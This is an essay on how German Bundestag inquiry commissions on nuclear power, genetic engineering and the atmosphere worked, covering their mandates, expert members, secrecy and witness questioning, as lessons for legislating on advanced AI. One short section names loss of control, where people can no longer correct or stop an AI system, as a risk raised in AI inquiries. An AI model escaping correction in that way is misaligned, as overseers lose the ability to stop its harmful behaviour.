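# What parliamentary inquiries into nuclear power, genetic engineering and climate teach lawmakers about AI risk

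## What a parliamentary inquiry commission is, and which ones are compared

A parliamentary inquiry commission is a temporary body that studies one subject in depth and reports to a parliament, usually before that parliament legislates. Governments can draw on ministries and advisory councils, but members of parliament have small staffs. When specialists disagree about how dangerous a technology is, an ordinary committee rarely has time to do more than hear both sides. Between 1979 and 1994 the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the German federal parliament, ran commissions on nuclear power, genetic engineering and the atmosphere, and it kept extensive written records of how they worked. Lawmakers in several countries now face similar disputes over advanced AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as today's most advanced.

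### The Enquete commission

The German body is the Enquete commission (*Enquete* is an old word for an official investigation), a temporary Bundestag inquiry in which members of parliament and outside experts sit together and both vote. *Enquete-Kommissionen des Deutschen Bundestages* (Heyer and Liening, 2004), the parliament's own guide, traces it to critics' fear in the 1960s that members would end up relying on opinion polls and lobby associations for information. Since 1949 the Bundestag had used its investigative powers only to clear up scandals, while the ministries had grown and taken on advisers. A national congress of lawyers discussed mixed commissions of legislators and experts in 1964, and on 18 June 1969 the Bundestag wrote them into its rules of procedure.

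Those rules are the only legal basis for Enquete commissions, which prepare decisions on large and important subjects. The German constitution doesn't mention them, although it does provide for investigative committees, which take evidence on alleged wrongdoing in government. Gill's critical study of the genetic engineering commission, *Die Bundestags-Enquete zur Gentechnik* (1991), describes the two bodies as similar in procedure, except that outsiders can vote in an Enquete commission.

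One parliamentary group, or five percent of the members, can propose a commission, and the Bundestag then decides by simple majority. A quarter of the members can also demand a commission, and the Bundestag then has to set one up. On disputed technologies, an opposition can use this second route to force an inquiry that the governing parties would rather avoid. The motion must state the commission's task. According to Gill, that text is the minority's one chance to prevail against the majority, and the Social Democrats gave up that chance in the 1984 debate on genetic engineering when they sought a joint mandate with the Christian Democrats.

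The parliamentary groups normally agree on the experts, and the president of the Bundestag then appoints them. If the groups cannot agree, each names a share in proportion to its seats. Federal civil servants are ineligible. Groups look for experts whose general outlook supports their own, but Heyer and Liening report that experts feel much less bound by a party line than legislators do and often argue hard with legislators on their own political side.

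An expert member can vote, propose motions and write a minority opinion (*Sondervotum*), which the Bundestag prints with the majority's report. Experts may not chair a sitting, and may join the commission's official trips only in exceptional cases. Legislators hold more power than these restrictions alone suggest. The chair and the groups' spokespersons are always legislators, and the spokespersons meet beforehand to discuss the agenda, whom to invite to hearings and which contractors to use for outside studies. The full commission makes the final decisions on these matters, but Heyer and Liening acknowledge a danger that expert knowledge ends up subordinate to party bargaining. The parties have also usually given legislators at least half the seats, so that the experts cannot outvote them.

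A commission must submit its report early enough for the Bundestag to debate it before the parliamentary term ends. The report must include recommendations as well as a survey of the science, and some expert members apparently need to be reminded of this. If a commission cannot finish in time, it submits an interim report, which the Bundestag uses to decide whether the work should continue. The experts may not speak in the final debate, and most of them watch it from the visitors' gallery.

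A commission cannot introduce a bill. The Bundestag either takes note of its report or refers it to the standing committees. Because little of the term is left by then, the next parliament often handles the follow-up. For example, the second atmosphere commission completed its final report on 31 October 1994, and the newly elected Bundestag's environment committee dealt with it the following March (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit*, 1995).

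The formal rules have changed little. Under the version published in October 2025 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), a quarter of the Bundestag's members can still force a commission, and the deadline is the same. A commission is still normally limited to nine members besides those whom the parliamentary groups send from their own ranks, although the groups have long agreed to exceed that limit. The Bundestag now also has a permanent alternative. Its research committee orders technology assessments, which are organised studies of a technology's likely effects for those who must decide about it.

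### Select committees, hearings and royal commissions

Few parliaments give outsiders a vote in their inquiries. A select committee, the usual form in Britain and New Zealand, consists only of legislators appointed by parliament. In the British House of Commons, the whole House elects most of the chairs, and each party elects its share of the other members. The committee takes evidence from witnesses and reports back to parliament. Neither the witnesses nor the specialist advisers whom such committees often hire can vote, even when the advisers help draft the text.

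In the United States Congress, the basic unit is a hearing held by a standing committee or subcommittee. Each chamber appoints its own members to the committees on the parties' nominations. The chair, who comes from the majority party, chooses the subject and invites most of the witnesses, though in the House of Representatives the minority can demand at least one day for its own witnesses. Only legislators vote, and often there is no vote, because a hearing can end with a transcript and no findings. German standing committees also hold hearings, and the minority there has stronger rights. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, a quarter of the lead committee's members can force a public hearing on a bill, and the committee must then hear the people they name. If the committee has capped the number of people it will hear, the minority can name only its proportional share.

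The European Parliament can set up a temporary committee, which its present rules call a special committee, for an initial period of up to twelve months. The Parliament appoints the committee from among its own members, roughly in proportion to the size of the political groups, and only those appointed can vote in it. The committee reports to the full Parliament, which can amend or reject the report. Adopting a report does not itself change the law, since in almost all cases only the European Commission can propose European legislation.

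Government ministers choose the members of a royal commission, and the monarch or governor-general formally appoints them. Ministers also write the terms of reference, which state what the inquiry must examine and by when, whereas in a parliamentary inquiry the terms of reference are a resolution of the house. The commissioners, often a retired judge and a few specialists or public figures, agree on the report among themselves, and legislators do not vote on it.

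Governments, not parliaments, appointed several of the obvious comparison cases. These include New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification and Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which reported on nuclear power in 1976 and on the release of genetically modified organisms in 1989. Germany's Benda Commission, on reproductive medicine and human genetics, was also a government body. It sat at the same time as the Bundestag's genetic engineering commission, and Gill notes that the two had two expert members in common. Such bodies are useful for studying how to take evidence from a divided public, but much less useful for studying what happens when legislators and experts have to vote on the same text.

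### The main inquiries

The table lists the five Bundestag commissions, with one European and one New Zealand inquiry for contrast.

| Inquiry | Dates | Voting members | Question | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future nuclear energy policy, first commission (Bundestag) | March 1979 – June 1980 | 7 legislators, 8 experts | Should Germany use or give up nuclear power, and what should it do about the Kalkar breeder reactor? | 1980 report with joint criteria and energy scenarios, and divided votes on recommendations |
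| Future nuclear energy policy, second commission (Bundestag) | Parliamentary term 1980–1983 | 7 legislators, 8 experts | Much the same, with the Kalkar decision approaching | Two rival risk studies of the Kalkar reactor |
| Opportunities and risks of genetic engineering (Bundestag) | August 1984 – January 1987 | 9 legislators, 8 experts | What can the technique do in health, food, raw materials, energy and the environment, at what risk, and where are the limits in humans? | 1987 report, including a proposed release moratorium |
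| Precaution for the protection of the atmosphere (Bundestag) | October 1987 – 1990 | 11 legislators, 9 experts (later apparently 11) | How far have ozone loss and warming gone, what causes them, and what precautions are possible? | Three reports: ozone layer, tropical forests, greenhouse effect |
| Protection of the atmosphere (Bundestag) | April 1991 – October 1994 | 13 legislators, 13 experts | Which concrete measures should each sector of the economy take? | 1992 report before the Rio conference; final report in 1994 |
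| Temporary Committee on Human Genetics (European Parliament) | 2001 | Legislators only | How should Europe treat new genetic techniques in medicine? | A report that the full Parliament rejected |
| Royal Commission on Genetic Modification (New Zealand, government-appointed) | 2000 – 2001 | 4 commissioners, no legislators | What are the country's options on genetic modification? | 2001 report in favour of proceeding with caution |

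A release moratorium is a temporary ban on putting genetically modified organisms into the open environment. Rival studies are two risk analyses of the same object, in this case the SNR 300 reactor at Kalkar, by teams with opposed views. The SNR 300 was a prototype fast breeder, a type of reactor that can produce more fissile material than it consumes. In December 1978 the Bundestag let construction continue but said it would decide again before the reactor could start up. According to its *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1980), the Bundestag then set up the commission unanimously on 29 March 1979, partly to prepare that decision.

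The membership figures for the atmosphere commissions vary between sources. The first commission was originally meant to have nine legislators and nine experts. On 27 November 1987, before it first met, the Bundestag raised the number of legislators to eleven because more members wanted to take part than there were seats. The member list of November 1988 in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erster Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission Vorsorge zum Schutz der Erdatmosphäre* (1988) also has eleven legislators and nine experts. Heyer and Liening give "9/11" for the experts, presumably because two more joined later. The second commission's mandate, as excerpted in German History Intersections' *Enquete-Kommission „Schutz der Erdatmosphäre“ (1994)*, provided for thirteen legislators and thirteen experts, plus one non-voting member each from two small groups, Alliance 90/The Greens and the PDS, the successor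 to East Germany's ruling party.

Among the German cases, only the nuclear commissions had a majority of experts, and only by one seat. The first commissions on each subject are harder to rank by workload than their reputations might suggest. The first nuclear commission held 22 full sittings in about thirteen months, the first atmosphere commission held 27 in its first eleven months, and the genetic engineering commission held 55 over more than two years.

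### What lawmakers have to judge about AI

Witnesses in recent parliamentary inquiries into AI have raised three kinds of risk from advanced systems: misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses a system to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or to get help with a biological weapon. An accident is an unintended failure, such as when a system that a hospital or power company relies on fails in a way nobody had tested for. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system's harmful behaviour. Lawmakers can ask for past incidents of misuse and accidents and reason from them. No such record exists for the gravest loss-of-control scenarios, so arguments about them rely on laboratory tests, analogies and forecasts of what later systems will be able to do.

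Experts can disagree about a risk for different reasons. They may dispute a fact, as when two engineers calculate different consequences for the same reactor accident. They may agree on the facts but differ over values, such as how much danger a given amount of electricity is worth, or whether anyone should alter human embryos even if the procedure were safe. Or the data needed to settle the question may be missing. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erster Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Schutz der Erdatmosphäre“* (1992), the second atmosphere commission listed such gaps, including the accuracy of climate forecasts and the effects on particular regions. More calculation may resolve a dispute over facts but not one over values, so it matters which kind a parliament faces. In real inquiries, the kinds are mixed. The Deutscher Bundestag records that the first nuclear commission jointly adopted criteria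 for judging energy systems, which seem to be a matter of values, but divided over reactor safety, which seems to be a matter of fact. This is probably because people can agree on a list of criteria without agreeing on how much weight to give each, and because calling a reactor "safe enough" depends on how much risk someone will accept as well as on a calculation.

### What a few cases cannot prove

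Five commissions in one parliament and a few foreign cases cannot establish what causes a good inquiry, because too much varies between them. The first nuclear commission had an expert majority, a Social Democratic chairman and a specific reactor decision ahead of it. The atmosphere commissions had Christian Democratic chairmen and no expert majority, and the science they studied was becoming more certain while they worked. They could also build on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances that governments had concluded a month before the Bundestag voted to set up the first of these commissions. If German law on those substances then changed quickly, the commission or the treaty may deserve the credit, and reading the files will not fully separate their effects.

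The cases are also not independent, because the commissions shared members. A working habit found in several inquiries may therefore be the habit of the same few people. Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich, a philosopher of nature from Essen, was an expert member of the first nuclear commission and of both atmosphere commissions. Six of the nine experts on the first atmosphere commission in November 1988 returned for the second. Heinrich Seesing, a Christian Democrat, sat on the genetic engineering commission and then on the first atmosphere commission.

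There is also no agreed measure of success. One can judge an inquiry by whether laws followed, whether its forecasts held up, or whether opponents accepted the result, and it may do well on one test and badly on another. Verdicts on the genetic engineering commission differ widely. Heyer and Liening count it among the major commissions that won the institution public attention, while Gill subtitled his study an object lesson in political non-decision. Neither source is neutral, since Heyer and Liening's guide is a parliament's description of itself and Gill wrote as an opponent of the way that parliament had handled the technology. The commissions' own reports, which supply most of the detail, need the same caution.

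A small set of cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The first nuclear commission included Klaus Knizia of the electricity company VEW and Günter Altner of the Institute for Applied Ecology in Freiburg, and it still produced joint criteria and a joint set of scenarios for the next fifty years. This example shows that opposed experts can write a common text.

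## How the terms of reference limit what an inquiry can find

Members of an Enquete commission can interpret their terms of reference but not rewrite them, and a majority can reject an unwelcome proposal as outside those terms. Two plenary debates in 1984 show how the parties arrived at the wording of the genetic engineering commission's terms.

### From two motions to one text

The Greens had suggested a commission in autumn 1983, but they held too few seats to force one. In March 1984 the Social Democrats, then the largest opposition party, took up the idea, and both parties tabled motions that spring. The Greens wanted the commission to draw up measures for stopping genetic engineering experiments, along with a "positive list" of experiments that could go ahead as revocable exceptions. That task would have decided most of the commission's answer in advance. In their motion, titled "Social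 consequences of genetic engineering", the Social Democrats asked for a study of opportunities and risks from ecological, economic, legal, social and safety standpoints.

In the first debate, on 25 May, the Social Democrat Wolf-Michael Catenhusen said that his party was using the minority's right to a commission and offered to consider other groups' wishes for the text, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Stenographischer Bericht, 72. Sitzung* (1984). Catenhusen, who later chaired the commission, saw an opportunity because society had not yet split into camps over genetic engineering. He did not expect members to argue about "exit or entry", as the parties had over nuclear power.

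Hanna Neumeister, for the governing Christian Democrats, rejected the Greens' motion as too limited. She supported the Social Democrats' motion, though she objected to its title. Erika Hickel, for the Greens, wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that supporters of genetic engineering would have to show that its consequences were foreseeable and desirable and that nothing else could do the same job. She argued that the state should stop funding the research until the population had agreed to it.

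The research committee then merged the motions. It voted down both the stop and the positive list, and Hickel complained that the Social Democrats had sided completely with the Christian Democrats on this. The new title, "Opportunities and risks of genetic engineering", was a smaller concession than it seems, because the Social Democrats had already used the phrase "opportunities and risks" in the body of their own motion. Otherwise, Gill finds, the committee kept most of the Social Democrats' wording, with some additions from the governing parties. One addition limited the study to applications "currently emerging", above all in health, food, raw materials, energy and environmental protection. In another, the governing parties asked for measures to promote research for sensible uses.

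The chemical workers' union had pressed for a commission, and one of its board members, Jürgen Walter, became an expert member. His article *Für eine sozialverträgliche Entwicklung der Biotechnologie* (Walter, 1984) quotes the adopted text at length. Besides the general survey, the Bundestag set four particular tasks:

- to examine conflicts between the freedom of research and other basic rights;
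- to work out criteria for the limits of using the new methods on human cells and human beings;
- to suggest criteria for guidelines and safety standards in industry;
- to propose ways of promoting research for sensible applications.

On 29 June the Bundestag debated the joint text. Neumeister welcomed the new title as a broader basis for the work. Explaining what she wanted from the inquiry, she said that politicians had to create public acceptance of new technology and, where citizens lacked insight into its usefulness, replace that insight with information and trust (Bundestag, *Stenographischer Bericht, 78. Sitzung*, 1984). Hickel replied that parliaments are always tempted to appoint commissions when they do not want to act, and that this one looked designed to leave everything as it was.

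Catenhusen took a middle position. In an interjection that Gill quotes, he said the commission might conclude that one or more applications had to be ruled out because nobody could control them. The Greens, by contrast, considered the whole technique uncontrollable.

### What the wording left out

Gill argues that the added wording steered the commission towards the intended benefits. The list of fields omitted biological weapons, which he considers an existing application. Limiting the inquiry to applications then in sight discouraged speculation about later combined effects, for example from "biochips", and discussion of the larger worry that people were gaining general control over living things. Effects that cut across the listed fields, such as lost jobs or harm to poor countries, received less attention.

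The mandate was looser than this criticism suggests. The words "above all" preceded the fields and "in particular" preceded the four tasks, so the commission was free to add to both. It did discuss biological weapons, although some Christian Democrats tried at the start to keep the subject out and, Gill reports, did not entirely succeed. He complains that the commission then blamed the well-known weakness of international controls and avoided the harder problem that civilian and military research are almost impossible to tell apart. The defence ministry had told the commission that nobody could say where a peaceful justification ended. The mandate's wording can hardly explain why members gave that so little weight.

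Longer-term effects fared worse. Johannes Reiter, a Catholic theologian and expert member, proposed commissioning a study of what genetic engineering meant for evolution. The biologist Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker lectured the commission on the subject. He thought the main danger was that the technique would succeed, since people would spread engineered organisms because they performed better by human standards, and genetic diversity would shrink. Wolfgang van den Daele, a philosopher of science and an expert member on the Social Democratic side, had hoped for something closer to safety engineering, and asked whether the argument could predict experiments. Weizsäcker conceded that he had no hard data for part of it. Van den Daele, Catenhusen and Walter then proposed not commissioning the study from him because, they said, he had missed the topic.

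According to Gill, members often cited the mandate when they wanted to defeat motions from the Greens. That is plausible, but he does not identify a particular sitting where this happened, and the commission classed its minutes as confidential. In the refusals he describes in detail, members mostly gave other reasons.

The Greens appealed to the mandate too. In June 1985 Hickel's successor on the commission tabled a motion, *Richtlinien der Zentralen Kommission für biologische Sicherheit zum Schutz vor Gefahren* (Dann, 1985), about the government's plans for the laboratory safety guidelines. She took the mandate to require a final verdict on the dangers of genetic engineering by the end of 1986, and objected that the research minister was not waiting for it. She read more into the mandate than it said, since it asked for a survey and recommendations. The mandate also did not bind the ministry.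 Gill reports that the minister was preparing to relax the guidelines and refused either to delay or to give the commission a say.

### Judging one technology or comparing alternatives

The 1984 mandate did not require the commission to ask whether alternatives to genetic engineering could meet the same needs. The commission agreed early on to consider alternatives, half-heartedly in Gill's view and against resistance from the Free Democrats' member. When the Greens asked for a comparison of industrial and organic farming, Voigt, a Christian Democrat, insisted that alternatives be considered only where genetic engineering showed high risks. The majority saw no such risks in farming and postponed the question. It eventually recommended that the federal government study how well organic farming performs. Hickel had wanted the question of need answered first, but under Voigt's condition a technique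 had to look dangerous before the commission could ask whether it was needed.

Five years earlier, the Bundestag had given its nuclear commission very different instructions. Under the 1979 mandate, which the Bundestag printed in full, the commission had to set out the decisions that parliament could or must take in future. The first of five specific points called for criteria for accepting nuclear energy and a comparison with the possibilities and risks of other energy sources. Two more covered alternative fuel cycles and the Kalkar breeder, and another covered the effects of energy technology on social life. The last required the commission to describe and assess the possibilities and consequences of giving up nuclear energy.

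The commission turned these five points into seven fields of work. The first was whether Germany needed nuclear energy. Nine of the 24 working-group meetings and eight full sittings dealt with this field, which led to the four energy paths, or scenarios, in the report. Knizia and Altner both belonged to its working group. At the opening sitting the chairman, the Social Democrat Reinhard Ueberhorst, asked supporters of nuclear power to help design an energy supply that could manage without it, and asked opponents to define criteria that would make nuclear power acceptable if engineers could meet them.

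Both the nuclear mandate and the weaker 1984 text were compromises between parties. For the nuclear mandate, the research committee combined a motion from the Social Democrats and Free Democrats with one from the Christian Democrats. The 1985 commission on technology assessment had a similar origin. *Technologiefolgenabschätzung durch das Parlament* (Böhret and Franz, 1985) describes how a Social Democratic motion on effects on workers and democratic influence competed with a text that the other three groups supported, and it describes the joint version as more detailed than what came before. Merging motions therefore does not have to remove the awkward questions. The public was already arguing in 1979 about whether to abandon nuclear power, and a commission that ignored the question would have had little credibility, whereas the two large parties could still agree to leave the equivalent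 question out in 1984.

Ueberhorst later criticised the genetic engineering commission for this. In a 1990 essay that Gill quotes, he argued that a study of the "opportunities and risks" of cars, reactors or medicines starts too narrowly, because it leaves no room for a dispute about different future systems of transport, energy or health care. In his view, the real political choice is usually between different combinations of technology and social organisation, rather than between using a technique and not using it. He also considered the method circular, because an inquiry that follows the branches of one technology depends on specialists in that technology, who should not be expected to question it as a whole.

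Van den Daele had given the main reply in 1987. Civilian nuclear power has one narrow purpose, producing electricity, so a commission can compare it with other ways of producing or saving electricity. Genetic engineering has uses in medicine, farming, industry and waste treatment, and nobody in 1984 could list them all, so a commission could have compared it with alternatives only for selected examples. The same difficulty arises with general-purpose AI.

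This reply is a valid objection to a full comparison, but it does not justify refusing a partial one, and farming was an obvious example to choose. Walter's own article shows how such a comparison might have begun. He started from problems such as chemical pesticides and polluted groundwater, and offered plant genetics as an alternative to current practice. The commission could have compared plant genetics with organic farming as another answer to the same problems. Gill accepts that genetic engineering was harder to compare than nuclear power, but notes that the commission never discussed this difficulty before it rejected the Greens' proposals.

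### How far the mandate determined the result

Gill argues that the mandate, and the interests that emerged while the parties negotiated it, largely determined the commission's work, and that later developments mostly followed from them. He uses the term political "non-decision" to mean that parliament appeared to deal with the technology while industry and the ministries kept control of its course. The Social Democrats hoped that an alliance with the Christian Democrats would help their reform proposals, and the governing parties wanted the government's plans to continue. Gill argues that an inquiry on these terms was bound to break a question of principle into many technical ones.

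The commission's members began with the fields of application and agreed on a set of questions that they called free of value judgements, leaving political questions for later. Hickel objected that an inquiry into applications always comes too late. General themes such as jobs, the Third World and biological weapons first appeared in the work plan in August 1985, a year after the start. The commission began drafting its assessments and recommendations only in the second half of 1986, when most of its time was gone. But the members chose this order themselves. They could have started with social effects and basic rights, which the mandate had named from the beginning.

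Van den Daele admitted much of what Gill alleges. In his 1987 account, the commission accepted established values and constitutional principles without question. It aimed at concrete legislation and avoided deeper analysis that might have endangered its minimal consensus, because a shared text had the best chance in parliament. As a result, its report lost much of its power to mobilise people and provoke conflict. By this account, the members made the trade-off deliberately, and they could have made it under a broader mandate too.

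Van den Daele also gave a more practical explanation, which was that research on the social, economic and cultural consequences of genetic engineering was underdeveloped and nobody could make up for that in the few weeks available to prepare a hearing. If he was right, a stronger instruction to study these consequences would have helped only with money and time for new research. He was defending work he had taken part in, so his account needs some caution, but he admitted enough of its weaknesses to be credible on this point.

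Other participants were more positive. Walter thought the mandate allowed the commission to examine technical risks, likely misuse and dangers to society, though he wrote this in October 1984, about two months into the work. Catenhusen said in 1987 that the report had channelled the public debate without cutting it off. Gill accepts this description but regards the channelling as the problem. Rainer Hohlfeld, who worked in the commission's secretariat, observed almost every kind of outcome in its groups, from one side getting its way to members learning from each other. The groups all worked under the same mandate, so it cannot explain why their outcomes differed.

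The release moratorium is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the thesis. After the dispute over Weizsäcker, the commission sent ten scientists questions only about the biological risks of releasing organisms. Almost all the ecologists advised caution. Supporters of the technique then gave up some of their positions and accepted a five-year moratorium on releasing engineered micro-organisms. They also agreed that the safety guidelines should have a basis in law. Industry and the main research funding body attacked these results, and Bundestag records show that its family and health committee recommended in November 1988 that parliament drop the moratorium. If the mandate had settled everything in the technology's favour, it should not have led to recommendations that the technology's supporters then had to fight. Gill himself calls the moratorium a small answer to the large question that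 Reiter had raised.

A weaker version of the thesis is more convincing, namely that the wording allowed the majority to avoid certain questions and that the majority often did so. The 1979 text required members to study giving up nuclear power, even if they disagreed about it. It is less clear that the Social Democrats would have secured a similar requirement by insisting on their own motion in 1984. The passages Gill and Neumeister quoted from it contain no request for a comparison with alternatives, and the Social Democrats had helped to vote down the Greens' proposals. Even with a stricter mandate, the same majority would have voted on the conclusions.

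## Who is heard, and how witnesses are questioned

The governing parties held five of the nine legislators' seats on the genetic engineering commission, and the Social Democrats and Greens held the other four, so the eight expert members could decide any disputed vote. The choice of these experts in the summer of 1984, and of witnesses later, probably shaped the report as much as the mandate did.

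### The eight expert members

The parties appointed five of the experts for their scientific reputation and three as representatives of associations.

| Expert member | Field or organisation | Position, as Gill describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gisela Nass-Hennig | Medicine and molecular genetics | Rather conservative, but outspoken about safety |
| Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker | Genetic engineering, Munich Gene Centre | Flexible compared with the hardliners in his field |
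| Erwin Deutsch | Law | Defender of scientists' professional freedom on many similar commissions |
| Wolfgang van den Daele | Philosophy of science | Hard to pin down, with a good name among left-liberals |
| Johannes Reiter | Catholic theology | Conservative on ethics, with a more holistic view of nature |
| Jürgen Walter | Chemical workers' union | Allied with the industry's representative |
| Hans-Jürgen Quadbeck-Seeger | Pharmaceutical industry | Representative of the industry |
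| Erwin Odenbach | Federal Medical Association | Representative of a conservative profession |

The parliamentary groups agreed on all eight names together instead of each naming a share. The Greens, who were new to parliament, gained little from this method, although it seems to protect small groups by letting them withhold agreement. Gill quotes the journalist Mathias Greffrath, who wrote in 1988 that Catenhusen was still pleased at having manoeuvred the Greens into a consensus that left them underrepresented. Letting each group name a proportional share might not have helped them either, since they held only about one in twenty Bundestag seats.

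The first nuclear commission had included Günter Altner as a declared opponent of nuclear power. None of the eight experts on genetic engineering had a comparable role, and none was an ecologist, although the release of engineered organisms was one of the main safety questions.

Some of the experts took positions that their affiliations would not have predicted. Reiter often joined the Greens' member, Erika Hickel, in asking the commission to discuss questions of principle, and Nass-Hennig pressed hard on safety. But there were few such people, so each absence mattered. Hickel had to give up her seat under her party's rotation rule, and Nass-Hennig died before the commission finished its work. Greffrath considered two of the three Social Democratic legislators absent, one physically and the other mentally.

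The section on farm animals suggests what this could mean in practice. The commission's staff had found that a large increase in one trait harms the animal's general physiology and health. After Nass-Hennig's death, the working group responsible for the recommendation consisted of two Christian Democrats and Winnacker, and it saw no objection to using genetic engineering in animal production. The report printed recommendations like this one at the front, and the staff's reservations in some 400 pages of small print behind them.

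The commission also chose its witnesses, and van den Daele admitted in 1987 that for a time it refused anyone recognisably from the left-wing or "alternative" camp. He did not say how long this lasted or who insisted on it, but he had little reason to invent a failing of his own commission. He added that the critics it did hear did not broaden the discussion much. That may be true, but the commission could not know what the more outspoken critics it turned away would have contributed.

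### How critics built their own expertise

Opponents of nuclear power had faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Anna Maria Schmidt explains in *Die ungeklärten Gefahrenpotentiale der Gentechnologie* (2022) that the researchers who assessed reactor risks often worked for employers that had financed the technology, and critics doubted that they could judge it freely. Lawyers, economists, scientists, environmentalists and members of the Protestant church therefore founded the Öko-Institut, the institute for applied ecology in Freiburg to which Altner belonged, to study environmental problems without depending on money from the state or industry. It mainly wrote expert opinions and found specialists for groups that needed them. But it did accept government contracts, and in the mid-1980s it wrote a report on the dangers of genetic engineering for Joschka Fischer, the Green environment minister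 of Hesse.

Regine Kollek and Beatrix Tappeser, two biologists who had left laboratory research, brought the Öko-Institut into the genetic engineering debate. Kollek had worked at a virology institute in Hamburg, studying how cancer develops. She resigned because she did not want to help make agents that could cause disease in humans and might escape by accident. Tappeser, an immunologist, worked for the Greens' expert group on genetic engineering and sat on the Öko-Institut's board.

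Kollek then joined the staff of the Bundestag commission. The parties had ignored the Greens' wishes for expert members, so they gave more weight to the Greens' proposals when they filled the nine full-time staff posts. This was weak compensation, because staff scientists could attend the sittings but speak only when a member asked them something. Gill blames this rule for contradictions like the one over farm animals, since the staff wrote the surveys of the evidence and the members wrote the conclusions.

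### Closed sittings and an open symposium

The commission held 55 full sittings and 46 working-group meetings. It heard outside experts 18 times, in formal hearings or less formal briefings. It also commissioned four outside studies and asked scientists, institutes, authorities and companies for written statements.

When the Bundestag debated the mandate in June 1984, Catenhusen encouraged churches, unions, scientists and the wider public to contribute comments and critical questions. The commission he chaired then held its sittings and most of its hearings in private, over the Greens' objections. Its minutes were confidential and usually short. Members said the secrecy was meant to keep their deliberations independent of public influence.

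Secrecy probably made some concessions easier. The members who represented industry and research accepted the release moratorium and a legal basis for the safety guidelines, and their own organisations then attacked both. The same members might have conceded much less if those organisations had been in the room. Members of an inquiry also need to be able to ask basic questions and change their minds without the press reporting it.

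These reasons apply to negotiations among members, but they are much weaker for hearings, where witnesses report what they know and other specialists could correct them if they could listen. They also don't explain why the commission excluded the Greens' staff specialist on genetic engineering, who already worked inside the Bundestag. Other Enquete commissions solved this problem differently. In this one, the Greens' only member had to follow six fields of application without an adviser beside her, while the larger groups could divide the work.

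Confidentiality also made the commission hard to check. Gill reconstructed some of its arguments from internal papers, but only in 1991, after the Bundestag had passed its genetic engineering law. The historians von Schwerin, Klassen and Brandt (2023) take a kinder view in *Gentechnik und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, crediting the commission with seeking political transparency and taking in the views of critics outside parliament. They compare it with the earlier process, in which a small circle from government, industry and the Max Planck Society, a large research organisation, designed Germany's first major funding programme for genetic engineering. By that standard, a commission with a Green member and critical scientists on its staff was an improvement, although outsiders still could not follow its arguments.

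In March 1986, Kollek, Tappeser and Altner responded with a public symposium in Heidelberg on the unresolved hazards of genetic engineering. An audience and invited journalists heard thirteen lectures and two panel discussions. The Öko-Institut, an environmental association and several foundations paid for the event. According to Schmidt, the organisers expected the commission's report to underrate the risks and wanted to prepare the public to read it critically. The symposium and the commission shared several participants. Nass-Hennig gave a lecture, and so did the biologist Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker, who had already testified to the commission. Hickel and Rainer Hohlfeld, another member of the commission's staff, joined the discussions. Some commission members disliked Kollek arguing in public for views that she could raise only indirectly in its sittings.

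The symposium was also selective. Its subjects included biological weapons, cancer and AIDS. In a debate on the origin of AIDS, the geneticist John Collins considered it implausible that the virus came from a laboratory. Kollek argued that nobody could rule out engineered viruses or prove the manipulation afterwards, though she did not say that the AIDS virus came from a laboratory. In Schmidt's reading, she left the audience with a horror scenario. Schmidt regards the event as political activism in the form of a scientific conference, and as a way for critics to avoid the charge of being emotional. Because the organisers had a declared position, the public heard a fuller case against the technology than the commission did, but did not hear a balanced account.

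When the commission reported in January 1987, the Öko-Institut complained that the commission had wasted the chance for an open debate before genetic engineering came into use. Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst's press review *1987* reprints the complaint.

### Weizsäcker's testimony

Weizsäcker's appearance before the commission is the best documented example of how it questioned a witness. His argument that the technique's success was the main danger ran roughly as follows:

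1. Engineered organisms perform better than natural or conventionally bred ones by a standard that people set, such as yield.
2. People therefore spread them, which gives them a large advantage over their competitors.
3. Genetic diversity on farmland shrinks as the other varieties disappear.
4. Worldwide trade also removes the isolation between habitats in which separate lines can develop.
5. When a new disease or an ecological change arrives, there may be too few unusual variants left for some to survive by chance.

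He thought the last step could also apply to humans if people altered their own genes. In this account, even if nothing went wrong in a laboratory and an organism passed every safety test, it could still do harm because farmers everywhere wanted it.

Van den Daele therefore missed much of the argument when he asked whether one could use this to predict the outcome of experiments. He explained that evolutionary theory had played an important part in the American safety debate of the 1970s. Gill considers that debate a warning because it narrowed to whether certain weakened laboratory strains of the bacterium *E. coli* could start an epidemic. Scientists answered that the strains very probably could not. This was useful, but it did not cover ecological damage other than disease, and researchers soon worked with other organisms as well.

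The commission also discussed Weizsäcker's claim that the first release of an engineered organism would cross a cultural Rubicon. He conceded that this was a metaphor unsupported by hard data. Winnacker replied that people had already crossed the Rubicon by accepting agriculture. This reply is partly persuasive, because Weizsäcker had indicated that genetic engineering would strengthen existing trends in industrial farming. But if farming was already reducing diversity, speeding up that loss could still be harmful. Winnacker thought such effects could be limited, but apparently did not say how.

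The commission then refused him the follow-up study, although parts of his argument could have been tested. Researchers could, for example, have examined how far earlier high-yield crops had displaced local varieties, and what happened when a new disease reached them. A study could have shown that he was wrong, or that the effect was too small to matter. By refusing it, the commission gave up its best chance of getting the missing data.

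Members could not agree on another author for the study. They justified sending a questionnaire to ten scientists by saying it would bring in a greater variety of interpretations. It brought in a wider range of people but did not widen the range of questions. The ecologists who advised caution based their argument on species that people had moved to new regions. They wrote that the consequences were hardly possible to predict even for these ordinary organisms, and that past introductions had caused serious problems.

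The ecologists may have persuaded members where Weizsäcker failed because they could point to a record of damage and to a specific act, the release, that a parliament could restrict. But nobody had asked them what would happen if engineered crops worked well and farmers planted them everywhere, so Weizsäcker's question remained unanswered.

### The burden of proof

Asking a witness for hard data can favour one side when there are none, depending on who has the burden of proof. In the commission's debates, the technology could normally go ahead unless critics showed that it was harmful, so missing data counted against the critics. Under the reversed burden that Hickel had proposed, missing data would have counted against the supporters.

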